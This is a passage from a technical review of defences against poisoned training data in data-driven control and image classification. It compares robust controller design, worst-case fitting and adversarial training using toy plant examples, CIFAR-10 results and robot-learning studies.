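They repeated the comparison on a transport aircraft with four states and two inputs, using 50 datasets for each error size. For errors between about 0.0016 and 0.0025, they report feasibility more than 75% higher with the joint method. That method is still only a sufficient test for entry-by-entry limits, and it adds a multiplier for every entry in the data. Sasahara's benchmark tests used the fixed conversion, so some of the gaps in the table might disappear with the joint method.

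Bounding the sum of the error's squared entries is tighter than the inequality on ΔΔᵀ, because it limits the total error across all directions, while the inequality lets the error reach its full size in several directions at once. Huang, Camlibel and van Waarde (2026), in *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control*, give exact design conditions for the tighter bound, and the number of unknowns does not grow with the length of the recording. They prove that this bound allows a strictly smaller set of errors whenever there is some noise, more than one state and more than one sample. Their result covers only process disturbances, so it can't yet replace the bound in Sasahara's program, where the attacker also changes the recorded inputs and states.

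The shared Lyapunov function also adds caution, because it guarantees stability even if the plant switches between compatible systems at every step, which a fixed plant never does. Suppose one closed-loop matrix has rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 0), and another has rows (0, 0) and (1.5, 0). Each brings any state to zero in two steps, and every weighted average of the two is also stable. But alternating between them can multiply the state by 2.25 every two steps, so no single Lyapunov function covers both. A compatible set that produced these loops would therefore get no certificate, even if the controller stabilised every plant in it. Li and colleagues note that the shared function adds no caution when the data are noise-free. No one has measured how much it adds on Sasahara's benchmarks.

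### What more data can repair

Sasahara's recordings were short, and a longer experiment might fill the gaps in the table. Kaminaga and Sasahara found some support for this. On the transport aircraft, they designed controllers from recordings of 10 to 1,000 samples, with 500 random datasets at each length, and measured how strongly random disturbances affected the resulting loop. Performance improved steadily as the recordings got longer and approached that of a controller designed from the true model.

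However, this result depends on the errors being random, and an attacker has no reason to choose them that way. Kaminaga and Sasahara drew theirs uniformly from the allowed set. In a long recording, such errors nearly reach the bound in every direction and are almost uncorrelated with the signal, so only plants close to the true one are consistent with the data.

If the engineer in the toy example repeats the clean experiment ten times, the squared residuals of every candidate plant grow tenfold. The allowance 9ε²(1 + a² + b²) also grows tenfold, because there are ten times as many entries to falsify, so the compatible set and the limit of 0.12 stay the same. The conversion doesn't cause this, since the entry-by-entry limit of 0.155 doesn't change either. Both limits stay the same because an attacker who can alter every reading by ε can repeat the same alteration in every run.

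More data do help if the attacker's total change is fixed, as with the bound for VRFT. Ten repetitions would let the engineer in the toy example tolerate a total change about 3.2 times as large. If ε is an absolute limit rather than a percentage of the signal, making every input and state ten times larger raises the limit there from 0.12 to 1.2.

Kaminaga and Sasahara prove that the program has no solution unless the smallest singular value of the stacked inputs and states is at least ε√((2n + m)T). This is quick to check before running the solver, and a recording that does not meet the condition needs better excitation or a smaller ε. Meeting it does not guarantee a solution. For the toy recording, the condition rules out any ε above 0.30, but the program already fails at 0.12.

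Keeping a trusted copy of the inputs is often easier than running a stronger experiment. Kaminaga and Sasahara's method lets the engineer specify which parts of the data may be wrong, and removing the inputs from that list raises the limit in the toy example from 0.12 to about 0.16. Trusted inputs can also make up for missing samples. In one example, they used only five samples from the transport aircraft, too few to determine the dynamics of its four states and the effects of both inputs. They kept the second input at zero throughout and treated the recorded inputs as exact. The program still found a stabilising controller, which used only the first input.

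### Choosing ε after a refusal

If the program has no solution, lowering ε until it finds one can produce a controller that doesn't stabilise the real plant. In the falsified toy recording, two readings are off by 0.5 and 0.6, and the program has no solution at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.05 it returns K = -2.37 and certifies that this gain stabilises every compatible plant. The real plant isn't among them, and its state grows by about 17% a step under this gain.

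The refusal at ε = 0.1 was also partly luck, because the uniform shift that Digge and colleagues use produces a toy recording that passes at that bound, with a certified gain of about 0.7 that makes the real state almost double at every step. No choice of ε protects against an attacker who can write anything to the recording, so the engineer has to base the bound on something outside it, such as a second instrument or a limit on what an intruder could reach. If that evidence supports only a bound at which the program fails, the remaining options are to protect more of the data, run a stronger experiment or keep the controller already in service.

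## Adversarial training against poisoned data

Adversarial training produces a controller even when robust design finds none, but it does not prove that the controller is stable. It alternates between searching for the most damaging change within the bound and adjusting the parameters to withstand that change. Several studies have shown that it works for image classifiers trained on poisoned images. However, researchers use the term for three procedures, one of which does not address poisoning.

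### Three procedures with one name

The original procedure protects a finished classifier against false inputs. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss, which is large when the model's answer is wrong. Training solves

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y).

Each round of training changes a batch of examples by a few steps of gradient ascent on the current model's loss, keeping each change within ε, and then updates θ on the changed batch. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls this a heuristic. The model must give the right label at every point within ε of a training example, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. Training adds examples for a few of them, without guaranteeing that the model will satisfy the rest.

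For a controller, δ would be a false reading or a disturbance during operation, and ℓ the control cost of a simulated run. Training against δ doesn't help if the simulated plant itself comes from poisoned data. The falsified toy recording describes the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.5u(t). Suppose the engineer chooses K to minimise the largest next state from x = 1 when the reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. That value is |1.2 + 0.5K| + 0.25|K|, and K = -2.4 still minimises it. The resulting controller tolerates false readings on the falsified plant but makes the real plant unstable.

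Worst-case fitting, the second procedure, considers changes to the whole dataset. Write D̂ for the recording that the engineer has, which may be poisoned, L for the loss on a whole dataset, and ρ for the perturbation bound on the dataset as a whole. The problem is

minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ; D̂ + Δ).

The loop alternates between searching for the worst Δ with θ fixed and improving θ with Δ fixed. If L is an average over separate examples, and each can change independently by up to ε, the maximum splits into one search per example. The loop is then the original adversarial training loop run on poisoned data, so classifier researchers can reuse existing code. The maximum does not split this way for a control recording, because each reading ends one transition and starts the next. Treating the transitions as separate examples allows changes that could not occur in a continuous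 recording, which makes the fit more cautious than necessary.

The third procedure trains on simulated poison. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, designed it for attacks that leave a classifier's overall accuracy intact but make it mislabel one chosen image, or any image that carries a trigger pattern. In simplified form, the training loop runs as follows:

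1. Split a batch at random into a poison part P and a target part T, and pick a wrong label for T.
2. Run a known poisoning attack for a few steps, to find the small change Δ* to P that would do most to teach the current model the wrong label for T.
3. Update θ to reduce ℓ(θ; P + Δ*) + ℓ(θ; T), using the original labels for both parts.

The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know which images an attacker has altered. Geiping and colleagues used five attack steps per batch, where the original attack takes 250. Five steps were enough because the defender attacks the exact model being trained, whereas a real attacker has to work with a substitute model.

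### Why worst-case fitting might work

The argument for worst-case fitting is short. Suppose the clean recording D lies within ρ of the poisoned recording D̂. Then D is one of the datasets covered by the maximum, so for every θ

L(θ; D) ≤ the maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ; D̂ + Δ).

Reducing the right-hand side lowers an upper bound on the loss for data the engineer has never seen. The argument doesn't depend on what the attacker wanted or how they chose the change. Farokhi (*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, 2020) derived performance guarantees on the original data by training for the worst distribution near the poisoned one. Tao, Feng and colleagues (*Better Safe Than Sorry*, 2021) proved the inequality for any classifier and any data distribution, provided the attacker moves no example by more than ε.

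The inequality gives no protection if ρ is too small. As with ε in robust design, the engineer has to choose ρ using information from outside the recording, and no finite value covers the unlimited attacker that Shinohara and colleagues assume. The uniform-shift attack by Digge and colleagues changes the toy readings by 4.76 in Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares), while the clean readings have a norm of only 4.12. A ball of radius 4.76 around the poisoned readings would even include a recording in which every reading is zero.

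Choosing a very large ρ to be safe makes the ceiling too high to be useful. Tao and colleagues tried different defender's bounds against image attacks of size 0.5. The best bound was about 0.4 for two of the attacks and 0.25 for two others, and 0.1 was enough to weaken a fifth attack. So the argument requires a larger bound than the one that worked best. They could tell which bound worked best only because they had clean test images.

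The inequality is also guaranteed only for the true maximum. A gradient search may stop before finding the worst change, and the resulting loss can then be lower than the loss on the clean data. Tao and colleagues suggest replacing the search with certified training methods for a better guarantee. For linear regression, a formula gives the exact maximum.

Even if the engineer chooses the right ρ and computes the maximum exactly, adversarial training only limits a fitting loss, and neither VRFT's loss nor a model's prediction error measures stability.

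### Worst-case least squares as a penalty

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied regression in which the regressors Φ and the targets v both contain bounded errors. If the square root of the summed squares of all the errors is at most ρ, the worst-case residual is

‖Φθ - v‖ + ρ√(‖θ‖² + 1).

The errors ΔΦ and Δv add ΔΦθ - Δv to the residual. The length of this addition is at most ρ√(‖θ‖² + 1), where the square root is the length of θ with an extra entry of -1. An attacker reaches this limit by choosing errors that make the addition point in the same direction as the existing residual. The inner search can therefore be replaced by a penalty on the size of the parameters.

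El Ghaoui and Lebret interpret this as Tikhonov regularisation, the standard penalty on squared parameters, with a rigorous rule for setting its strength. The computation takes about as long as one singular value decomposition. *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, published the same year (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997), solves a related problem for engineers who know bounds on their data errors in advance. Neither paper is about attackers, but the mathematics is the same whether a bad sensor or an attacker causes the worst error.

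To see what the penalty does to a controller, suppose the engineer with the toy plant knows that a = 1.2 and estimates b from the one step with a nonzero input. An input of 1 should move the state by 1 beyond its natural growth, but the falsified recording shows a movement of 0.5. Worst-case fitting chooses b to minimise

|0.5 - b| + ρ√(b² + 1),

and the engineer then sets K = -1.2/b.

| ρ | Estimate of b | Ceiling on the residual | Residual on the clean step | Gain | Real closed-loop number |
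|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | -2.40 | -1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | -2.40 | -1.20 |
| 2.3 | 0.48 | 2.57 | 0.52 | -2.49 | -1.29 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.33 | 0.65 | -3.39 | -2.19 |

With ρ = 0, the clean step lies outside the ball and its residual exceeds the ceiling. Raising ρ to 0.5 puts the clean step just inside the ball, and its residual of 0.50 is below the ceiling of 0.56, as the inequality guarantees. But the gain is still -2.4 and the real plant is still unstable. The estimate doesn't change until ρ passes about 2.24, because the recording fits b = 0.5 exactly and, up to there, any other value raises the residual by more than it lowers the penalty. Beyond that point, the penalty lowers the estimate of b, which increases the gain's magnitude and worsens the instability.

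Noise has little effect on this result. If the engineer had recorded two such steps, with movements of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the clean values of 0.9 and 1.1, the smallest sufficient bound would be about 0.71. The estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.48, and the gain would become -2.51.

When the attacker inflates b to 8, any ρ between about 1.01 and 2.09 happens to give a stable loop. But the clean step is 7 away from the falsified one, so the argument holds only if ρ is at least 7. With ρ = 7, the estimate of b falls to 0.14, the gain is -8.3, and the real state grows about sevenfold at each step.

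Both failures arise because b is fitted for prediction, but the controller divides by it. The engineer could replace the residual inside the maximum with stability, which turns the problem back into robust design. If the input is trustworthy and the recorded movement of 0.5 may be wrong by up to 0.5, then b could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. No gain stabilises the plant when b = 0, so the problem has no solution. Knowing this is more useful to the engineer than having a gain of -2.4 and a valid ceiling on the prediction error.

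In VRFT the parameters belong to the controller itself, so the penalty shrinks the controller. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, work out how far this goes when each sample's regressors may move separately by up to δ. The objective becomes the average of

(|vᵢ - φᵢᵀθ| + δ‖θ‖*)²,

where φᵢ holds the regressors for sample i. The size ‖θ‖* is the sum of the absolute parameters if δ limits each entry, and the ordinary length if δ limits the length of the change. For regression, Farokhi proved that his relaxed version of worst-case training leads to the same measure of parameter size.

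Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if a model has more parameters than samples, and the samples' regressors are linearly independent, the worst-case fit reproduces the training data exactly, including any poisoned values, for every δ up to a threshold. They also prove that all parameters become zero once δ reaches a second threshold. For a VRFT controller with one parameter, whose virtual errors always have the same sign as the recorded inputs, that second threshold is the average size of the virtual error, weighted by the size of the input. Worst-case fitting therefore switches the controller off only when the bound δ is as large as the signal itself. Switching the controller off is safe if the plant is stable without it, but the toy plant is not.

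### Poisoned images

The experiments on classifiers are more encouraging. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks changed pixel values in the training images by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and left the labels correct. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that the resulting classifier labelled correctly. Guessing would score about 10%.

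| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| Changes from a trained network | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Each image pushed towards its own class | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| One wrong-class pattern per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
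| One own-class pattern per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 83% and 87% against every attack, but lowered accuracy on clean images by more than nine percentage points. Random noise of the same maximum size helped very little. Random noise was also a poor guide to attacks in Sasahara's tests on controllers.

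The attacks add faint patterns that predict each image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way learns these patterns rather than the original image content. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on any feature that a perturbation of the permitted size could erase.

The shape of the set of permitted changes matters as well as its size. Tao and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where either half is enough to identify the class. Networks learned only the digit, and their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when the digit was random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training that allowed the same small change to every pixel, and it made no difference. Tao and colleagues instead allowed the digit to change completely and kept the photograph fixed, and accuracy with random digits rose to about 90%. Kaminaga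 and Sasahara's robust design similarly lets control engineers specify which parts of the recording may be wrong.

A year later, some of the same researchers found an attack that a matching bound does not stop. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers a classifier that learns from poisoned images and then faces false inputs in use. The poison strengthens faint features that really do predict the class. With attacker and defender both limited to 8/255, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so a check on clean images alone would suggest that the poison had improved the classifier. But accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on finished classifiers, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%.

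In a simplified model, they show why this happens. If the genuine feature has strength η and the poison adds ε, training against changes of size ε still leaves η for the classifier to rely on, so the defender needs a bound of ε + η. They also prove that, for any data and any attack limited to ε, training with a bound of 2ε is enough to give the intended robustness against changes of size ε. This is because a poisoned example and an adversarial input can each lie ε from the clean example in opposite directions, which puts them 2ε apart. With a bound of 14/255, accuracy under AutoAttack recovered to 48.63%, while clean accuracy fell to 80.00%.

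This doesn't contradict the clean-loss argument, which covers only clean test data. More recent poisons have reduced accuracy on clean data too. Researchers call them "unlearnable examples" because they are meant to let people stop companies training on their pictures. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested ten such poisons on CIFAR-10 against several defence bounds, measuring clean accuracy. Their own poison, MI-UE, had a limit of 8/255.

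| Training images | No defence | Bound 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

When adversarial training used a bound of 8/255, eight of the ten poisons left accuracy within 2.4 points of the clean result. SEM, a poison designed with adversarial training in mind, was still very damaging at 4/255, but its effect disappeared at 6/255. MI-UE, which makes the network represent images of the same class similarly, still lowered accuracy by 14.5 points at 8/255.

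Contrary to the usual pattern, EntF did little harm without a defence, and accuracy fell as the defender's bound grew. Adversarial training at 8/255 as a precaution would have lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with doing nothing. The inequality still holds in such cases, because it limits the clean loss only by the worst-case loss, which an attacker can make large.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result. Adversarial training on its poisoned images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals. Part of that gap is probably the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses even on clean data, which was about nine points at 8/255 in the clean row above. Compressing the images as JPEG files before training is a better defence against these poisons than adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues found that it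 brought accuracy back above 80% for every poison they tried it on, including MI-UE.

### Results with simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials of each attack and counted how often the classifier gave the chosen image the attacker's label. For a network trained from scratch, their defence cut the success rate of one strong attack from 90% to 0%, and of another from 69.5% to 10%. Where possible, the attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers knew about the defence and trained their substitute models with it.

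They also compared defences in a setting where the defender retrains only the last layer of a network, and the attacker alters 1% of the images by up to 16/255:

| Defence | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Adversarial training, bound 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training, bound 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Simulated poison in 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.24% |
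| Simulated poison in 50% | 70% | 89.83% |
| Simulated poison in 75% | 10% | 88.64% |
| Filter based on spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% |

Simulated poison gave almost the same protection as ordinary adversarial training with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but only when it made up most of each batch. Training took about 40 minutes instead of eight. The filter did even better, because this attack clusters the altered images around the target, where a filter can detect them. When the defender trained the whole network from scratch, filters gave much less protection than simulated poison.

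The simulated poison also has to resemble the real poison. In one test, the attacker stamped a small trigger patch on 5% of the training images. Training with random noise patches reduced the success rate of a noisy checkerboard trigger from about 70% to 30%, but reduced that of a small logo only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other photographs reduced both rates to about 26%. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and barely helped, which suggests that the search failed to find it.

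### What might carry over to controllers

Since Russo and Proutiere published their attack in 2021, apparently no one has published a test of whether adversarial training keeps the real loop stable when the controller is fitted from poisoned data. The case for using it on such controllers rests on the clean-loss argument and the image experiments.

The inequality also holds for any loss on a recording, provided that the permitted set covers changes to the next states as well as to the regressors. The bound should still be doubled if an engineer fears interference with both the recording and the readings during operation, because two readings that may each be wrong by ε can differ by 2ε. The SEM result suggests that the engineer also needs a fairly accurate estimate of the attacker's bound, since the defence failed completely when its own bound was half the attacker's and worked when it was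 three quarters.

The accuracy figures for image classifiers don't carry over to learned controllers. The attacks on image data left every label correct, but in a control recording the next state serves as the label, and an attacker can falsify it. Tao and colleagues treat the training set as shuffled examples and leave sequential data, where an attacker could exploit the links between samples, to future work. A classifier that loses a few points of accuracy is also still useful, whereas a small error in a controller gain can make a stable closed loop unstable.

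Linear controllers probably don't share the resistance to poisoning that Zhu and colleagues found in simple image models. Linear classifiers kept more than 30% accuracy where deep networks fell to 10%, and a two-layer network lost less than one point to some of the attacks that severely degraded deep ones. They explain that a linear model uses the pixels directly, so a small change to the pixels stays small, while each layer of a deep network can amplify it. Linear control design can amplify errors in other ways, such as dividing by a poorly determined estimate of b, and tiny changes to the data were enough to make Sasahara's linear aircraft controller unstable.

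Training on simulated poison defends against attacks on single images, but the idea could apply to controllers. The engineer would alter the recording in simulation, estimate the plant from each altered version, and choose a gain that works for all of them. The result depends on a recording that may already be false, as it does when simulated attacks are used to measure exposure. Suppose the engineer starts from the falsified toy movement of 0.5 and simulates errors of up to 0.4 in either direction. The estimates of b then range from 0.1 to 0.9. At K = -2.4 the closed-loop number stays between -0.96 and 0.96, and no other gain does better in the worst case, so training returns the gain the attacker wanted. The real plant, with b = 1, lies just outside the simulated range. Starting from a trusted recording would put the simulated plants around the real one.

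## What adversarial training costs a controller on clean tasks

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of image classifiers on clean data by several percentage points, so it might also worsen a controller's performance on clean tasks. The evidence for controllers comes from studies of perturbations during operation, such as altered camera pixels or unexpected forces. It measures how the training method affects clean-task performance, not how well it protects against poisoning. It is still relevant here because training against poisoned data uses the same training loop if each sample can change separately.

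### A robot that follows a person

The best-known test is in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), where a wheeled robot follows a person from about a metre away. One neural network detects gestures in the camera images that tell the robot to start or stop following. A second network turns each laser scan, a list of 541 distances, into one of seven movement commands.

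The gesture network was trained on 1,825 images, with each pixel allowed to change by ε = 0, 1 or 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, where ε = 0 is ordinary training. For the scan network, a safety domain replaced the small neighbourhood around each example. This domain is a set of scans for which the robot must not drive forward. At level 1 it contains scans in which three neighbouring beams measure less than 20 cm. At level 2 one such beam is enough, and level 3 also raises the limit on the other beams from 3 m to 4 m. The training method computes a guaranteed upper bound on the network's error over the whole domain. The robot then went through seven scenarios with each network.

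| Network and training | Accuracy on clean validation data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Scans, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Scans, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Scans, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Scans, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

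The ordinary networks did best on the robot, but both were easy to attack. Changing each pixel by at most two steps turned a stop gesture into a start gesture, and an altered scan made the robot drive forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The networks with safety domains were immune to the second attack.

The gesture network, by contrast, lost accuracy on clean images without becoming robust. At ε = 2 it classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, while always answering "idle" would have scored about 45%. Part of the reason may be that Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers. With seven scenarios, the difference between seven successes and five could be chance, though the difference between seven and none could not.

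### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Average accuracy does not show how a robot will fail, so Lechner and colleagues define three kinds of error. A transient error is an isolated input with a high loss, surrounded by inputs the network handles well. An example would be a single misread camera frame that starts the robot while its operator stands still. The adversarially trained gesture network made mistakes in all seven scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues classify these mistakes as transient.

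A systematic error affects every input, as when a steering network always turns a few degrees too far left. A conditional error produces a high average loss in one region of the inputs and a low one elsewhere. The scan networks had conditional errors. At levels 1 and 2 they failed only while driving forward, close to the situations in which training had forbidden forward movement. The stricter networks also failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, such as the narrow hallway.

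They also argue theoretically that training with safety domains tends to cause conditional errors. They assume that the domains are bounded and never contradict the training labels. Training continues until the worst loss anywhere in the domains is at most δ, so the expected loss inside them is at most δ. For inputs outside the domains, they assume that the expected loss is at least the training loss, and that the training loss is at least δ because the task is hard to fit. The expected loss outside is therefore at least as high as the expected loss inside.

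This result is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. It compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't show that adversarial training raised the loss outside the domains. The assumption that the ordinary training loss stays above δ also contains most of the conclusion. A further argument compares the network with an ordinary one and concludes that the extra errors occur near the edges of the domains. (The printed inequality is reversed, apparently by mistake.) This argument assumes that distant examples do not affect each other and that retraining introduces no new errors. The robot's failures during forward movement fit this prediction and are better evidence for it than the proof is.

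### The follow-up with larger models

A year later, some of the same researchers checked whether newer methods had changed the result. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models on three tasks. They tried larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

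In a driving task, networks steered a simulated car from camera images, with 400 runs for each combination of model and bound. Most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the conditions in their training data. The larger network and the vision transformer performed best under heavy adversarial training, but no model could drive safely at the larger bounds. Adversarial training also made every model worse in autumn and at night, conditions that none of them had trained on.

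The gesture results were more mixed. In the table, clean accuracy is measured on new images collected to resemble real use, and accuracy under attack is measured on the original validation images with each pixel changed by up to 8 steps.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet152, ε = 4 | 50.8% | 52.6% |
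| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ε = 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| Large vision transformer, ε = 8 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Larger models generally did better under adversarial training. At ε = 2, the large vision transformer reached 89.6% accuracy on clean images and 67.1% under attack, compared with 83.3% and 48.0% for the small one. The ResNets were less consistent, and ResNet152 did worse than the smaller ResNet50 at ε = 4. With weight perturbation at ε = 8, the large vision transformer came within about five points of the best ordinary network on clean images and withstood most attacks. If its clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable measures, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the small ordinary transformer once an attacker alters more than about 6% of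 the images. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the loss of accuracy outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. However, the attack was a fairly simple gradient method, and the models were tested on new images as a substitute for a trial on the robot.

On the laser scans, widening the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy at level 2 from 76.3% to 78.5%. An ordinary network of the larger size reached 85.2%. No network with a safety guarantee reached 80%, the accuracy that seemed necessary based on the earlier robot trials.

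The 2021 verdict therefore still held for driving and laser scans in 2022, but looked doubtful for gestures. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walking robots on fixed datasets with adversarial changes added to the motor commands, and found no significant gain in robustness. That result gives no reason to reverse the verdict, though it concerns a different kind of perturbation.

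### The price in linear-quadratic control

For linear systems the price can be calculated. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, add two disturbances to the plant:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) + δ(t)

Here w(t) is random noise. The adversary chooses δ(t), which may depend on everything up to the current step but not on future noise. The budget ε limits the average squared size of δ(t). The nominal cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu with δ = 0, and the adversarial cost is the same average under the worst permitted δ.

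For neural networks, the training loop has to search for the worst disturbance, but here a formula gives it. The disturbance δ(t) is a fixed matrix times (A + BK)x(t) + w(t), which is where the state would otherwise go next. When the state is a single number, this pushes it further in the direction it was already going. The controller with the lowest adversarial cost comes from an equation much like the one for the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator. Solving it requires γ², the penalty on the adversary per unit of squared disturbance, and a binary search finds the value at which the adversary uses exactly its budget.

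Take the toy plant with equal weights on state and effort, noise of variance 1 and ε = 1, so that the adversary's disturbance has the same average power as the noise. With c = 1.2 + bK for the closed-loop number, the formulas reduce to

nominal cost = (1 + K²)/(1 - c²)
adversarial cost = 4(1 + K²)/(1 - c²)².

The table compares the best gain for each cost, first with the usual b = 1 and then with b = 0.25, which makes the actuator a quarter as strong.

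| Plant | Gain | Nominal cost | Adversarial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, best nominal gain | -0.79 | 1.95 | 9.39 |
| b = 1, best adversarial gain | -0.96 | 2.04 | 8.65 |
| b = 0.25, best nominal gain | -1.81 | 9.69 | 87.9 |
| b = 0.25, best adversarial gain | -2.89 | 12.12 | 62.8 |

With b = 1, robustness raises the cost by 5% in ordinary running and lowers it by 8% in the worst case. With the weaker actuator, it raises the ordinary cost by 25% and lowers the worst-case cost by 29%. If effort were not penalised, there would be no trade-off with b = 1, because K = -1.2 minimises both costs.

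Adversarial training raises the nominal cost further above its optimum as the budget ε grows. For b = 1, the increase is about 1% at ε = 0.1 and 5% at ε = 1, and it approaches 25% as ε grows without limit and the best gain approaches -1.2. For b = 0.25, the nominal cost approaches about 2.5 times its optimum in the same limit.

Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra nominal cost for systems of any size. Both bounds shrink as γ⁻⁴ when γ is large, which corresponds to a small budget. The upper bound rises when the system is hard to control, meaning the inputs can barely move the state in some direction. The lower bound rises when disturbances can easily move the closed loop. In a two-state simulation, the extra cost grew as they weakened the second state's effect on the first.

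Adversarial training need not make a controller much worse on clean tasks. On a linearised model of a Boeing 747, an adversarially robust controller performed about as well as the best nominal controller under purely random noise. It outperformed that controller and two standard robust designs when the average disturbance drifted slowly.

If the controller can't measure the full state, it also needs an estimator, which has its own trade-off between clean performance and robustness. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this trade-off worsens when the sensors reveal little about some part of the state. In the paper's simulations, weak inputs and uninformative sensors together made the trade-off more severe. An engineer can use the paper's bounds to see which plants will lose the most clean performance,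 but not to predict how much they will lose. For a one-state estimator, the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high.

These calculations assume that the engineer knows A and B. With the falsified value b = 0.5 and equal weights on state and effort, the ordinary design gives K = -1.17, which happens to work very well on the real plant. Designing for a disturbance budget of 1 moves the gain to -1.64, and larger budgets move it towards -2.4. The real plant becomes unstable when the gain reaches -2.2, at a budget of about 71. Preparing for larger disturbances during operation can therefore make a poisoned model more dangerous.

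### Accuracy and robustness in perception

A similar trade-off appears in systems that estimate their state from a camera. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a linear filter that combines the model's prediction with a measurement extracted from the image. The filter's gain K sets how far each measurement corrects the prediction. Accuracy means a low average squared error under the noise seen in training, and sensitivity is how fast that error grows if the noise increases.

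Along the best achievable combinations of sensitivity and nominal error, lowering the sensitivity provably always raises the error. These combinations range from the Kalman filter, which has the lowest nominal error, to K = 0, which ignores the camera and so has no sensitivity to its noise.

For example, suppose a single state shrinks by 10% a step, and the process and camera noise both have variance 1. The most accurate filter has a gain of about 0.6 and an error of 0.60, while a more cautious filter with a gain of 0.4 has an error of 0.73. If rain raises the variance of the camera noise to 4, the first filter's error rises to 1.84, but the cautious filter's rises only to 1.41.

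Al Makdah and colleagues study a simple linear filter's average performance when the variance of the noise changes. An attacker who chooses each false reading could do more harm, so their result does not directly measure how much adversarial training worsens performance on clean tasks. But it shows that a trade-off between clean performance and robustness can exist without neural networks or a poor search for attacks.

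Some of the caution in a robust design is also unavoidable. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) limits how strongly perception errors can affect the state. This limit is sufficient for the paper's guarantee, and the paper describes a class of examples in which the limit is also necessary.

### More data, smaller bounds and shields

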